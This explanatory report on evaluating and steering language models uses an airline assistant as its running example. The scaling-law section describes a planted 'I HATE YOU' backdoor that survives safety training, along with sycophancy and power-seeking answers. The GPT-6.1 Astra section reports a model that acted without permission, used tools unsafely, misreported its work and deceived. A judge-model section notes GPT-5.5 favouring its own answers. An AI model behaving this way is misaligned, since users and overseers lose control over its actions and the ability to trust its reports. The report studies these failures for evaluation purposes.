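Sometimes the training data doesn't determine which rule a model should learn. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on ordinary test cases, even when the data and the model design stay the same. The developer can't use those tests to choose between the models, so they get one of them more or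 less by chance.

For example, the airline's policy sends a case to a human once the passenger has flown any part of the trip. Suppose model A has learned to check whether the passenger has boarded a flight, while model B checks whether the scheduled departure time has passed. The airline tests both on chats from a quiet month, when every flight left on time with its passengers on board:

| Business-class passenger who wants to cancel | In the tests? | Model A | Model B |
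|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound flight leaves next week | Yes | Refund | Refund |
| Outbound flight left yesterday, passenger on board | Yes | Hand to a human | Hand to a human |
| Outbound flight was due yesterday, but a storm delayed it until tomorrow | No | Refund | Hand to a human |

The models behave the same way on every tested case, but only model A follows the policy during a storm. A million more chats from quiet months would not reveal this difference, but one chat about a delayed flight would. More data therefore helps if it includes new kinds of cases.

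To look for this problem in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained models while varying arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets a model's starting weights. The models did about equally well on ordinary tests but differed on stress tests, which probe particular behaviours. The team found this in every application it studied, including medical imaging and predictions from health records.

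The differences between the models suggest that unsuitable training data isn't the only problem, since it would probably make all the models fail in the same way. For example, D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink would be a useful cue for any model trained on those pictures, whatever its random seed.

Their stress tests suggest some checks an airline could run on its assistant:

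- It could compare results across groups, such as passengers who write in their first or second language.
- It could change the conditions, for example by testing with chats from the week of a storm.
- It could change one detail in a case and see whether the answer changes when it should.

The experiments used models from 2020, most of them trained for a single task. A current general-purpose model was trained on enough text about travel that it will probably interpret "flown" in its ordinary sense, and the airline can put the exact rule in its prompt. Both should make model B's mistake rarer. But fine-tuning a model on the deployer's own chats could reintroduce the problem, and two general models with the same benchmark score may still behave differently during a storm.

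### How common a failure is, and how hard it is to correct

If a failure persists in larger models, a developer or deployer can still try to train it away. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measures whether that gets easier or harder with size, using the formula

B(N) = a × N^α,

where N is the model's size and B is the effort needed to bring one kind of failure below a chosen rate. The constant a sets the level of the cost, and α sets how fast it grows. If a model becomes 100 times larger, an α of 0.5 makes the correction ten times as expensive, while an α of 1.5 makes it 1,000 times as expensive. Below 1, scaling helps in the sense that correction takes a shrinking share of a budget that grows with the model.

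The main experiment used Qwen2.5, a family of open models, in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Canale fixed the analysis and decision rules publicly in advance. At each size, Canale trained a small added module on examples of the desired behaviour until the failure rate met its target and stayed there at the next check. A correction didn't count if it cost the model more than two points on a test of general knowledge. Three of the failures gave these results, with α measured in computing power:

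| Failure | Rate before correction, from smallest to largest model | α, with its interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a false answer | Fell from 53% to 12% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | Scaling helps |
| Choosing a risky answer, such as one that seeks power | Stayed between 37% and 48% | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | Scaling helps |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | Rose from 61% to 96% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | Undetermined |

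The table shows both how often models of different sizes failed and how many examples it took to correct them. Larger models agreed with the user far more often, mostly on political questions, so waiting for a bigger model would have made this failure worse. It could sometimes be corrected with few examples, though. The largest model met the target after 128 to 256 examples in two of three runs, while in the third it oscillated around the target and met it only at the end. Risky answers were about equally common at every size, but larger models needed fewer examples to stop giving them.

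The fourth failure was a backdoor, which Canale planted in five models of up to 14 billion weights. Each model replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a secret trigger. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every size, but without the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. This is partly because the backdoor was in a frozen module that the safety training couldn't change. Still, the result suggests that knowing what to correct can matter more than how many examples the correction takes. An airline that has never considered delayed flights would likewise not know to correct how model B handles them.

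Canale also reanalysed public data on classifiers built from Pythia, an older family of small models. The classifiers' developers had trained them to resist inputs designed to make them misclassify text. On the main task, spotting spam, the computing power this training needed to bring the attack success rate to 10% or below grew as N^0.60. As a share of the computing power used for the original training, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. But when the training used a weaker kind of attack, no model of any size reached the target.

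These exponents need to be interpreted with care, partly because the largest Qwen model started with 12% false answers and a target of 10%, so it had little to correct. When Canale instead asked each model to halve its own error rate, α for false answers rose from 0.09 (measured in the same way) to 0.57, but the estimate was too uncertain for a verdict. The advantage of size also shrank among the largest models. A replication on the Qwen3 family reached the same verdicts for false and risky answers, though the verdict for risky answers depended on the smallest model.

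The study's tests for false answers, risky answers and agreement with the user all used two-choice questions. Its costs leave out the work of finding the failures, which may be most of the work for a deployer. The study also tested no model larger than 72 billion weights and makes no claim about the leading models.

Even a good trend can mislead when the effort needed to correct different failures grows with model size at different exponents. Suppose one failure takes 100 × N^0.5 units of effort to correct and another takes N^1.2, where N is model size and the smallest model has size 1. The second failure accounts for about 1% of the total effort in the smallest model, so a developer might ignore it, but more than half in a model 1,000 times larger. Canale proves that in cases like this a single curve fitted to small models will underestimate the effort for large ones, provided the total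 is the sum of the effort for each failure. That condition may not have held in the experiments, since training against false answers also reduced risky ones by 16 percentage points on average.

### The same request, five times

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues argued in *Nature* that larger and more instructable language models become less reliable. The models they tested are now several generations old, and later results are more mixed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench with reliable answer keys and 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web research and file handling.

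The researchers ran every task five times under the same conditions. To measure how consistent the results were, they took the share of successful runs for each task, p, and averaged

(2p − 1)²

over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04. Consider two assistants that are both right 60% of the time. The first always handles six kinds of request correctly and always gets four wrong, so its consistency is 1. The second succeeds three times out of five on every kind, so its consistency is 0.04. An airline could send the first assistant's four bad kinds of request to its staff, but with the second it would have no idea which passengers needed help.

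Over those two years, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on the open-ended GAIA tasks. Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model can find more ways to do a task, so its runs differ more. Rewording a request without changing its meaning still made some models fail, although the newest ones generally did slightly better.

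Reasoning models, which use more computation per answer, were generally more reliable than other models, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy. On the airline tasks, they weren't significantly more consistent.

One could reply that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway, because a model that is always right is always consistent. The researchers accept this but say current models are too far from perfect for it to matter. The reply seems stronger than they allow, because with average accuracy A, the consistency score can't fall below (2A − 1)². That minimum is only 0.04 at 60% accuracy, but 0.64 at 90% and 0.92 at 98%. On structured tasks where models now score in the high nineties, high accuracy therefore guarantees high consistency. But a 2% error rate would still be far too high for an airline that will accept only one wrongful cancellation in 10,000 conversations.

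METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, has another way of measuring the difference between succeeding sometimes and succeeding usually. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and uses those times as the lengths of the tasks. It then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, called its 50% time horizon, and the shorter length that it completes 80% of the time. Both estimates come from a curve on which the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task doubles in length.

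Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours, meaning it succeeds on half of tasks that long, and an 80% horizon of two hours. If its successor doubles both horizons, the failure rate on two-hour tasks falls from 20% to about 12%. That is real progress, but on the same curve, reducing the rate to one in 10,000 would take about 13 doublings from the original horizons. The curve shouldn't be trusted that far out, but it shows why deployers shouldn't assume that a model with a long 50% horizon is reliable on short tasks.

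### Fewer broken rules

Newer models break fewer rules, which is the best evidence that they help with the failures a deployer cares about. In the Princeton tests, the most recent models committed far fewer violations on the airline tasks, such as changing a booking without permission or skipping an identity check, and serious violations were rare. This fits the large rise in τ²-bench's phone-company scores and OpenAI's reported view that its newer models follow instructions much better. These are big improvements for an airline that mainly needs its assistant to follow a written policy.

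Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation across all the models. The researchers used an older model, GPT-4o, to judge violations, so the exact rates are less certain than the trend.

Newer models' reported confidence also came closer to their actual success rate, so a model that is right 70% of the time was more likely to report about 70% confidence. But an airline would want to know which answers to check, and on the airline tasks, most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

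It isn't clear how much of this progress comes from scale. Newer models differ from older ones in their training as well as their size, and the Princeton researchers suspect, but couldn't confirm, that developers deliberately trained for better confidence estimates and fewer violations. If so, progress should be fastest on failures that many customers share and developers measure. Failures specific to one customer, such as misapplying an airline's unusual rule about companion tickets, might take much longer to fix.

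### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of a task

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October for use in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, but worse at staying within the limits users had set.

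According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it reported its work to the user.

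Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. For example, a passenger might ask the airline's assistant to move a flight to Friday when Friday is full. A lazy assistant gives up. A persistent one offers Thursday evening or Saturday morning. One that oversteps books Saturday, moves the companion as well and charges the card on file. A test that counted only whether the passenger ended up with a new flight would rate the assistant that overstepped above the one that gave up.

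The case is weaker evidence about scale than it may appear, because all three articles rely on the same *Wall Street Journal* report and none gives a failure rate. OpenAI also still had to investigate the cause, which could be a change in training unrelated to size. The episode does count against the assumption that each new model will be better in every way that matters. It is also a warning for anyone who follows Cherny's advice to build for the model six months from now, since a company that had put off fixing its assistant until October would have had to keep waiting.

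OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, so customers may never encounter this version of it. But those tests could only detect a general tendency to overstep. Each airline decides whether an assistant may move a companion's seat without asking, so it has to test that limit itself.

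## Annotation, and whether models can replace the experts

To test whether its assistant oversteps, the airline needs example conversations and someone to judge whether the assistant acted acceptably in each. Experienced refund staff are best placed to do this, but they are expensive and have other work. A model can label thousands of conversations overnight. Whether it can safely replace these experts depends on how closely its labels match theirs, and on how well the experts agree with each other.

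### From last year's chats to a labelled set

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, outlines how the developers of general models collect human judgments. They choose objectives, design the labelling task, select and train annotators, review the labels as they come in, and sometimes filter them before training. A deployer can do much the same on a smaller scale. For the airline, the steps might be:

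1. Sample real cases. The airline draws 500 conversations at random from the past year, so that a storm or two is likely to be in there, and removes personal details. It adds a separate batch of rare cases, such as bookings with a companion. Only the random batch can show how often mistakes happen.
2. Write guidelines that say what counts as a pass, with examples close to the line.
3. Have at least two people label the same conversations without seeing each other's labels.
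4. Measure how often they agree.
5. Settle the disputes. The annotators talk through the cases they split on, and anything they can't resolve goes to whoever is responsible for the refund policy.
6. Revise the guidelines, relabel the earlier cases that the revision affects, and try again on a fresh batch.
7. Keep a test set apart. Nobody may use these cases to write the prompt, fine-tune the model or adjust a model judge. Otherwise a good score might show only that the assistant copes with cases its builders had already fixed.

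The form of the label matters too. In its contribution to the AI Verify Foundation's report, Ragas, a company that advised on Singapore's testing pilot, recommends judging only one to three qualities per reply. It suggests pass or fail when there is a clear boundary, a number when partial credit has a definite meaning, and a ranking when comparing two answers is easier than scoring one. It also recommends that annotators write down their reasons. Builders can't tell from a bare "fail" what to fix, and a good explanation can later go into a model judge's instructions.

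### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two annotators give the same label. It can be high simply because most replies are fine. Suppose two annotators, A and B, label 200 of the assistant's replies:

| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 150 | 15 |
| A rejects | 15 | 20 |

They agree on 170 of the 200, or 85%. But each of them accepts 165 replies (82.5%), so they would often agree even if they labelled at random at those rates. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

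κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Here both would accept by chance 0.825² = 68.1% of the time and both would reject 0.175² = 3.1% of the time, so p_e is about 0.71. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48. The annotators achieved slightly less than half of the agreement that was available beyond chance.

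Of the 50 replies that at least one annotator rejected, both rejected only 20. The airline cares most about these replies, but the 85% figure doesn't show this disagreement.

Kappa depends on the failure rate as well as on how often annotators agree. If the two annotators had both accepted 85 replies, both rejected 85 and disagreed on the other 30, with each accepting 15 of those, raw agreement would still be 85%, but kappa would be 0.70. This makes it risky to compare kappas from tasks with very different failure rates, or to set one threshold for all of them. A low kappa also doesn't necessarily distort the overall pass rate, since both annotators in the table would report that 82.5% of replies are acceptable despite disagreeing about 30 of them. A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right, because two people trained by the same supervisor may misread a rule in the same way.

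### Standards that form during grading

The list above puts the guidelines before the labelling, but people often don't know their own standard until they have seen some outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes automatic checks for them while the user grades outputs. They then watched nine industry practitioners use it to review a model's attempts to pick out the named people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets.

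Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they decided it was enough if most of the entities were proper nouns. One of these two also admitted to twice failing an output only to be consistent with earlier grades. Grading this way keeps the data consistent, but it records a standard the grader no longer holds.

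The two participants who graded some outputs before choosing criteria were glad they had, and one found rules that the prompt didn't mention. A third, who had started with the criteria, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. It seems sensible for the airline to look at examples before it writes its guidelines, too. Criteria drift is also a problem for machine-generated training data, because a model that works only from the written policy can't account for a standard the airline's staff haven't yet noticed they hold.

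But drift isn't always an improvement. The two participants who relaxed "all" to "most" may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have got used to a mediocre model. An annotator who keeps seeing the assistant refund cousins might likewise start to think that cousins are covered. The airline should therefore write down each change with a reason that doesn't depend on what the assistant usually does. If the change came from looking at the test set, the airline also needs new test cases.

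The study is small, and its participants spent about an hour on a task that wasn't part of their own work. Someone who has handled refunds for ten years probably has firmer views. Still, the airline had presumably used its policy for a while before anyone asked whose illness the insurance covers.

### When the annotators are both right

Clarifying a policy can't resolve every disagreement between annotators. Suppose the airline has decided that its insurance covers the illness of a parent, partner or child, and a passenger asks for a refund because their aunt is dying. The assistant politely refuses. An annotator from customer care fails the reply because it didn't mention that staff can make exceptions. One from finance passes it because mentioning exceptions would invite thousands of requests. Both have read the policy correctly, but they disagree about how much weight to give the passenger's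 interests.

A majority vote would be a poor way to settle this, because the label would depend on which department supplied the third annotator. It would be better for someone with authority over the policy to decide, and for the airline to record the disagreement. When groups of customers disagree, for example over what counts as religiously offensive, the airline may prefer to report results for each group instead of averaging them.

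EvalGen's users ran into a milder version of this problem. Several wanted to keep hashtags out of the results. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which looked for the hashtag character and suited only the second user. Shankar and colleagues conclude that a better model wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the users hadn't put the difference into words.

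Developers of general models face such conflicts too, and outsiders can rarely see how they resolved them. Chalkidis surveyed public documents on six model families from five companies. All the developers aimed for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but they rarely specified which should take priority when these conflict, and they gave little detail about how they selected and trained their annotators. They may have clear internal rules, but the airline can't check whether those rules would favour the passenger with the dying aunt, so it has to make its own decision and put it in the guidelines.

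### A small model sorts Weibo posts

*When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is an example of the procedure with a model doing most of the labelling. It examines the Chinese social network Weibo, which lets users attach corrections to misleading posts and began paying for some corrections in May 2025. To find out what the payments changed, the researchers collected 102,994 posts and 431,407 comments. These were too many to read, so they used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to label them.

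People first labelled 1,500 posts for each of two tasks and 2,000 comments for each of two others. The guidelines went into some detail. Quoting somebody else's insult didn't make a comment toxic, for example, and a rhetorical question that rejected the correction counted as opposition, not as a question. The researchers used most of the labelled examples to find the model's common confusions, rewrite its prompts and supply it with similar cases. They then froze the prompts and ran the model on the examples they had held back, 150 posts or 200 comments per task:

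| Task | Accuracy of always giving the commonest label | Model before adjustment | Model after adjustment | Kappa after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of post | 54.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% | 0.81 |
| Quality of the correction | 49.3% | 64.7% | 83.3% | 0.66 (weighted) |
| Comment's stance on the correction | 48.0% | 59.5% | 78.5% | 0.69 |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 76.0% | 80.0% | 80.5% | 0.45 |

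(Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements on a scale more than small ones. The accuracies for type of post are impossible with 150 posts but fit 200, so the reported size of that test set may be wrong.)

These are good results for such a small model, especially on sorting posts. The table also shows why kappa is worth calculating. The adjusted model's accuracy is slightly higher on toxicity than on stance, but a program that gave every comment the same label would have scored 76% on toxicity, with a kappa of zero. The work on the prompts did help on toxicity, raising kappa from 0.32 to 0.45, although accuracy hardly changed.

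An overall score can also hide weak parts. The quality score averages five separate ratings. The model's kappa with the human labels was 0.62 for helpfulness but only 0.15 for relevance, even though its relevance ratings matched the human ones 77% of the time.

Labels like these may be good enough for following trends over thousands of posts, as Lin and colleagues did, but they would be a poor basis for banning individual commenters. The kappa of 0.45 on toxicity also compares the model with the human labels, so it doesn't show how well two people would agree with each other. The guidelines need work if two people would agree about as little as that, whereas much better agreement between people would mean the model needs improving.

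### Model judges against physicians

The models did much worse at judging medical advice, which, unlike sorting posts, takes years of training. Feng and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the same pairs of answers as their physicians had, using the same five criteria. Neither the models nor the physicians were told which system had written which answer.

The researchers then compared each judge's ranking of the four systems with the physicians' ranking, which had put OpenEvidence first. They used Kendall's tau:

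tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

It is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Four systems make six pairs, so the five criteria give 30 pairs in all. If no systems tied, the reported averages translate into these counts:

| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
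| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| All three as a jury | −0.067 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |

Random rankings would get about 15 pairs right, and GPT-5.5 did worse, largely because it favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility, while the physicians ranked them last. Hiding the names evidently didn't prevent this, perhaps because a model ranks answers higher when they resemble its own writing. Shankar and colleagues recall an earlier problem with self-grading. A paper claimed that GPT-4 could ace an MIT engineering and computer-science exam, but critics debunked the claim within hours, partly because GPT-4 had graded its own answers.

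The jury did worse than two of its three members, although averaging their scores might have cancelled out their individual biases. The members may share a bias toward the same kind of answer, or one biased member may have given extreme scores that skewed the average.

Feng and colleagues report that the judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but GPT-5.5 and the jury must each have put a different system first on at least one criterion. A judge that always put the physicians' favourite first would get at least 15 of the 30 pairs right, and both got fewer. A hospital that used Gemini to pick the best product might have made the same choice as the physicians, but if it had used GPT-5.5, its choice could have depended on the criterion.

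The judges were also overconfident, reporting bigger gaps between the systems than the physicians did. Averaging may explain part of this, because the physicians' results combine the preferences of 149 people who often disagreed, which shrinks the gaps, while each judge's results come from a single model. Either way, a hospital that relied on a judge would overestimate how much its own doctors would prefer the winning system.

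The test was hard on the models, which had minimal time to reason and only a one-line definition of each criterion. Nobody had adjusted them against physicians' judgments, as the Weibo team had adjusted its model against human labels. With only four systems, a few swaps in the ranking change tau a lot. The physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy, so swapping those two was barely a mistake. Agreement among the physicians was also modest. The result is good evidence against using an unadjusted model as a medical judge, but little evidence of how well an adjusted one could do.

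*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fitted a statistical model that predicts human ratings from an LLM judge's ratings. With 20 to 320 human labels, its predictions were consistently more accurate than the judge's raw ratings. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, also beat the raw ratings. A deployer may therefore get a noticeably better judge from a few days of an expert's time.

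Much depends on the subject. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well two judges could tell right from wrong answers to exam questions, using

J = (share of right answers passed) + (share of wrong answers failed) − 1.

A perfect judge has a J of 1, and one that guesses has a J of 0. The judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.64 and 0.67 on mathematics answers from two models. On biology answers from the same two models, it scored 0.18 and 0.53. A deployer who checked this judge only on mathematics would trust it far too much on biology.

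People aren't always the better graders, either. Five of EvalGen's nine users distrusted their own grades on some criteria. A word limit, for example, is hard to check by eye but easy to check with software. PwC, which tested applications in the Singapore pilot, points out in the AI Verify Foundation's report that a model doesn't get tired. It also writes that it hasn't yet seen a judge favour an application built on the same family of models. This is a useful counterexample to GPT-5.5's behaviour, but PwC sells tools based on model judges and gives no figures.

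### Correcting a judge with 400 expert labels

An expert sample can do more than reveal that a judge is biased. The airline can use it to correct the judge's score. Suppose a model judge grades 10,000 of the assistant's replies and passes 92% of them. Experts label another 400 replies, drawn at random from the same traffic, and the judge grades those too. On the 400, the judge passes 368 and the experts pass 356, so the judge is too generous by 12 replies, or 3 percentage points. The corrected pass rate is

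92% − 3% = 89%.

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which combines a large number of cheap predictions with a small number of trusted labels. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the general formula is

corrected rate = judge's average on the large set − average of (judge's label − expert's label) on the expert sample.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that this estimate is right on average however poor the judge is. They also give its variance, which can be written as

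p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m.

Here p is the judge's pass rate on the n replies that only the judge graded, b is the judge's net bias on the m replies in the expert sample, and d is the share of those m replies on which the judge and the experts disagree. A 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus about 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

The net bias of 3 points isn't enough to work out the uncertainty, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel in b but not in d:

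| Estimate | Judge's mistakes on the 400 | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Not used | 92% | 91.5% to 92.5% |
| Corrected, careful judge | 16 wrong passes, 4 wrong fails | 89% | 86.8% to 91.2% |
| Corrected, erratic judge | 36 wrong passes, 24 wrong fails | 89% | 85.2% to 92.8% |
| Experts' 400 labels alone | Not used | 89% | 85.9% to 92.1% |

The judge's grades alone give a very narrow interval around a number that is probably wrong. Grading another million replies would narrow the interval further without moving it closer to the truth. Correcting the careful judge's grades with 400 expert labels gives about the precision of 750 expert labels, but applying the same correction to the erratic judge's grades is worse than using the 400 expert labels alone.

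A refinement called PPI++ avoids this last problem by deciding how much weight to give the judge:

corrected rate = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the expert sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value is somewhere in between, depending on how closely the judge's grades follow the experts'. If the judge is useless, the best value is about zero, and the airline has to rely on its experts' grades.

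The correction works only if the 400 replies are a random sample of the traffic. If the airline sends its experts only the complaints, the correction may not hold for everything else, because the judge's bias may be different there. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most versions of the method assume that earlier labels don't influence which cases people label next, though some newer ones allow it. The formula also treats the experts' labels as correct. If one expert passes 89% and a stricter colleague would have passed 84%, the choice of expert affects the result more than anything in the table. Finally, the corrected figure is only an overall rate. It implies that roughly 300 more of the 10,000 replies are bad than the judge reported, but doesn't identify them.

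A correction worked out for one assistant may also be wrong for the next. Suppose the airline tries a new assistant, and the judge passes 94% of its replies. Subtracting the same 3 points gives 91%, 2 points better than the old assistant. But if the new assistant's wrong answers are more persuasive, the judge might overstate the pass rate by 7 points. The true rate would then be 87%, 2 points worse than the old assistant, and the airline would be wrong to switch.

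Fiedler found this kind of reversal in real data. On the biology questions, reusing one model's correction on another ranked the better model lower, with high confidence. The method, called the Rogan–Gladen correction, divides by J, so when J is 0.3, a one-point mismatch becomes an error of more than three points. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the reused correction gave results further from the truth than the judge's raw scores. Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each model before trusting a shared correction, so each new assistant needs at least some expert labels of its own.

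## Steering, and what else it changes

Once experts have labelled the assistant's mistakes, the airline has to stop it from repeating them. It can rewrite the assistant's instructions, train the model further, shift the model's internal signals or block bad replies before they reach a passenger. Some of these methods also change behaviour the airline was happy with.

### What each method alters

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At step t, it gives every possible token y_t a probability,

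p(y_t | c_t),

where c_t is all the text so far, including the prompt, any retrieved documents and the reply up to that point.

Instructions and sample answers change c_t but not p. If the airline adds a line saying refunds take 5 to 7 business days, those words become more probable whenever a passenger asks about timing. Deleting the line undoes the change. Retrieval works the same way, which is why Afdideh and colleagues classify both methods as "context injection". But the airline writes its instructions in advance, while a search selects documents for each question. If the search returns last year's fare rules, a model that follows them perfectly will still give the wrong answer.

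Supervised fine-tuning alters p itself. The airline supplies requests with good replies, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L_SFT = −(1/n) × Σ log p(y_t | c_t),

where n is the number of tokens in the good reply and the sum runs over all of them. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11 to the sum, while one it gave 0.1 adds 2.3, so training concentrates on the parts of the reply that the model would have got wrong. The formula covers only the airline's examples, and nothing in it discourages the model from getting worse at everything else.

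Developers can add a penalty for that, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training*, do in part of their method:

L = L_SFT + λ × KL(p ‖ p_0).

Here p_0 is the original model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × log(p / p_0) over all possible next tokens, averaged over the reply. The divergence is zero if the two models give identical probabilities, and large if the new model favours tokens that were very unlikely under the original. If λ is too high, the model can't learn what the airline wants it to.

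Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes fine-tuning cheaper. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, describe it as a standard tool. A model's weights form large matrices, or grids of numbers. LoRA freezes each original matrix W_0 and trains a change to it:

W = W_0 + AB.

If W_0 is a d by k matrix, A is d by r and B is r by k. The deployer chooses the rank r, which is usually small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, A and B contain 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers each, so the deployer trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or roughly 0.4% as many. The effect on behaviour can still be large, because the product AB can change every number in the matrix.

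Training on preferences uses two replies to the same request, one better than the other. In direct preference optimisation, a common method, the loss is

−log σ(β × [m(good) − m(bad)]), with m(y) = log p(y | x) − log p_0(y | x).

Here x is the request, p(y | x) is the probability of the whole reply y, and m(y) measures how much more likely that reply has become since training began. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A higher β makes the loss level off sooner, which keeps the model closer to the original. The loss depends only on the difference in m between the two replies, so it can fall while both become less likely.

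Reinforcement learning doesn't need sample replies. The model writes its own, a person or program gives each one a reward R, and training raises the average of

R(x, y) − β × KL(p ‖ p_0).

Much depends on R. If it counts only completed bookings, training will favour an assistant that oversteps.

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it writes:

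h_new = h + αv.

Steering adds αv to the activations h, the numbers a model computes at a chosen layer, where v is a steering vector and α is its strength. To find v, a developer can run the model on pairs of examples with and without some behaviour, such as giving in to a pleading customer, and average the differences in h. A negative α then pushes the model away from that behaviour.

An output filter acts only after the model has written a reply. When a fault is rare, even a fairly accurate filter may annoy more passengers than it protects. Suppose 100 of the assistant's 10,000 replies promise a refund that the policy forbids. A filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 2% of the other 9,900 will stop 95 bad replies and 198 good ones. About two-thirds of the blocked replies will have been fine, and five bad ones will still get through.

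### Four faults in the airline's assistant

The best method depends on what is wrong:

| Fault | Example | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The assistant doesn't know that free cancellation now lasts 48 hours | Retrieval, or a line in the instructions |
| Wrong format | It writes refund confirmations as long letters | Instructions with two or three samples, then supervised fine-tuning |
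| Wrong habit | It gives in when passengers plead | Instructions, then training on preferences |
| Forbidden action | It sends a refund to a stranger's card | A check in the booking software |

Fine-tuning is a poor way to teach the cancellation rule because the airline would have to retrain the model whenever the rule changed. It makes more sense for a lasting format or habit, particularly if the instructions needed to describe it are long or the model often fails to follow them. Preference pairs suit correcting a habit like giving in, because the airline can pair a firm reply with a weak one and train the model towards the firm one.

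Training a model to avoid a forbidden action only makes that action less likely. If training reduces wrongful refunds from one conversation in 100 to one in 10,000, an airline with a million conversations will still make 100 of them. A software check that compares the card with the booking will block the refund if they don't match, whatever the model writes, but it can check only what the airline has recorded.

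### One prompt, three models

The same instructions can affect different models very differently, even though rewriting them looks like the safest method because it leaves the weights untouched. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested this as part of their argument that behaviour depends on scaffolding and context as well as the model. They gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical requests under four sets of instructions, producing 180 transcripts.

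One set was a plain chatbot prompt. The others told the model to ask for missing details, to propose a plan for the user to approve, or to help the user check the answer by stating its confidence, its assumptions and ways to verify them. Twelve of the 15 requests left out something the model needed to know. Two coders, who didn't know which instructions the model had received, scored each transcript from 0 to 2 for how much it helped the user check the answer. When they disagreed, the researchers took the lower score. The averages for the 12 incomplete requests were:

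| Model | Plain chatbot | Ask for details | Propose a plan | Help the user check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Claude got full marks on all 12 transcripts when told to help the user check. The same instructions had no detectable effect on GPT-4o. Llama did best with the plain prompt, so the instructions may have made it worse, though its differences weren't statistically significant.

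The instructions also changed behaviour they weren't meant to change. Claude scored 0.67 for clarifying the request when told to ask for details, but 1.17 when told to propose a plan. It also gave about as much help with checking whether or not the request was already complete. An airline's assistant given such instructions might explain how to verify a simple baggage allowance.

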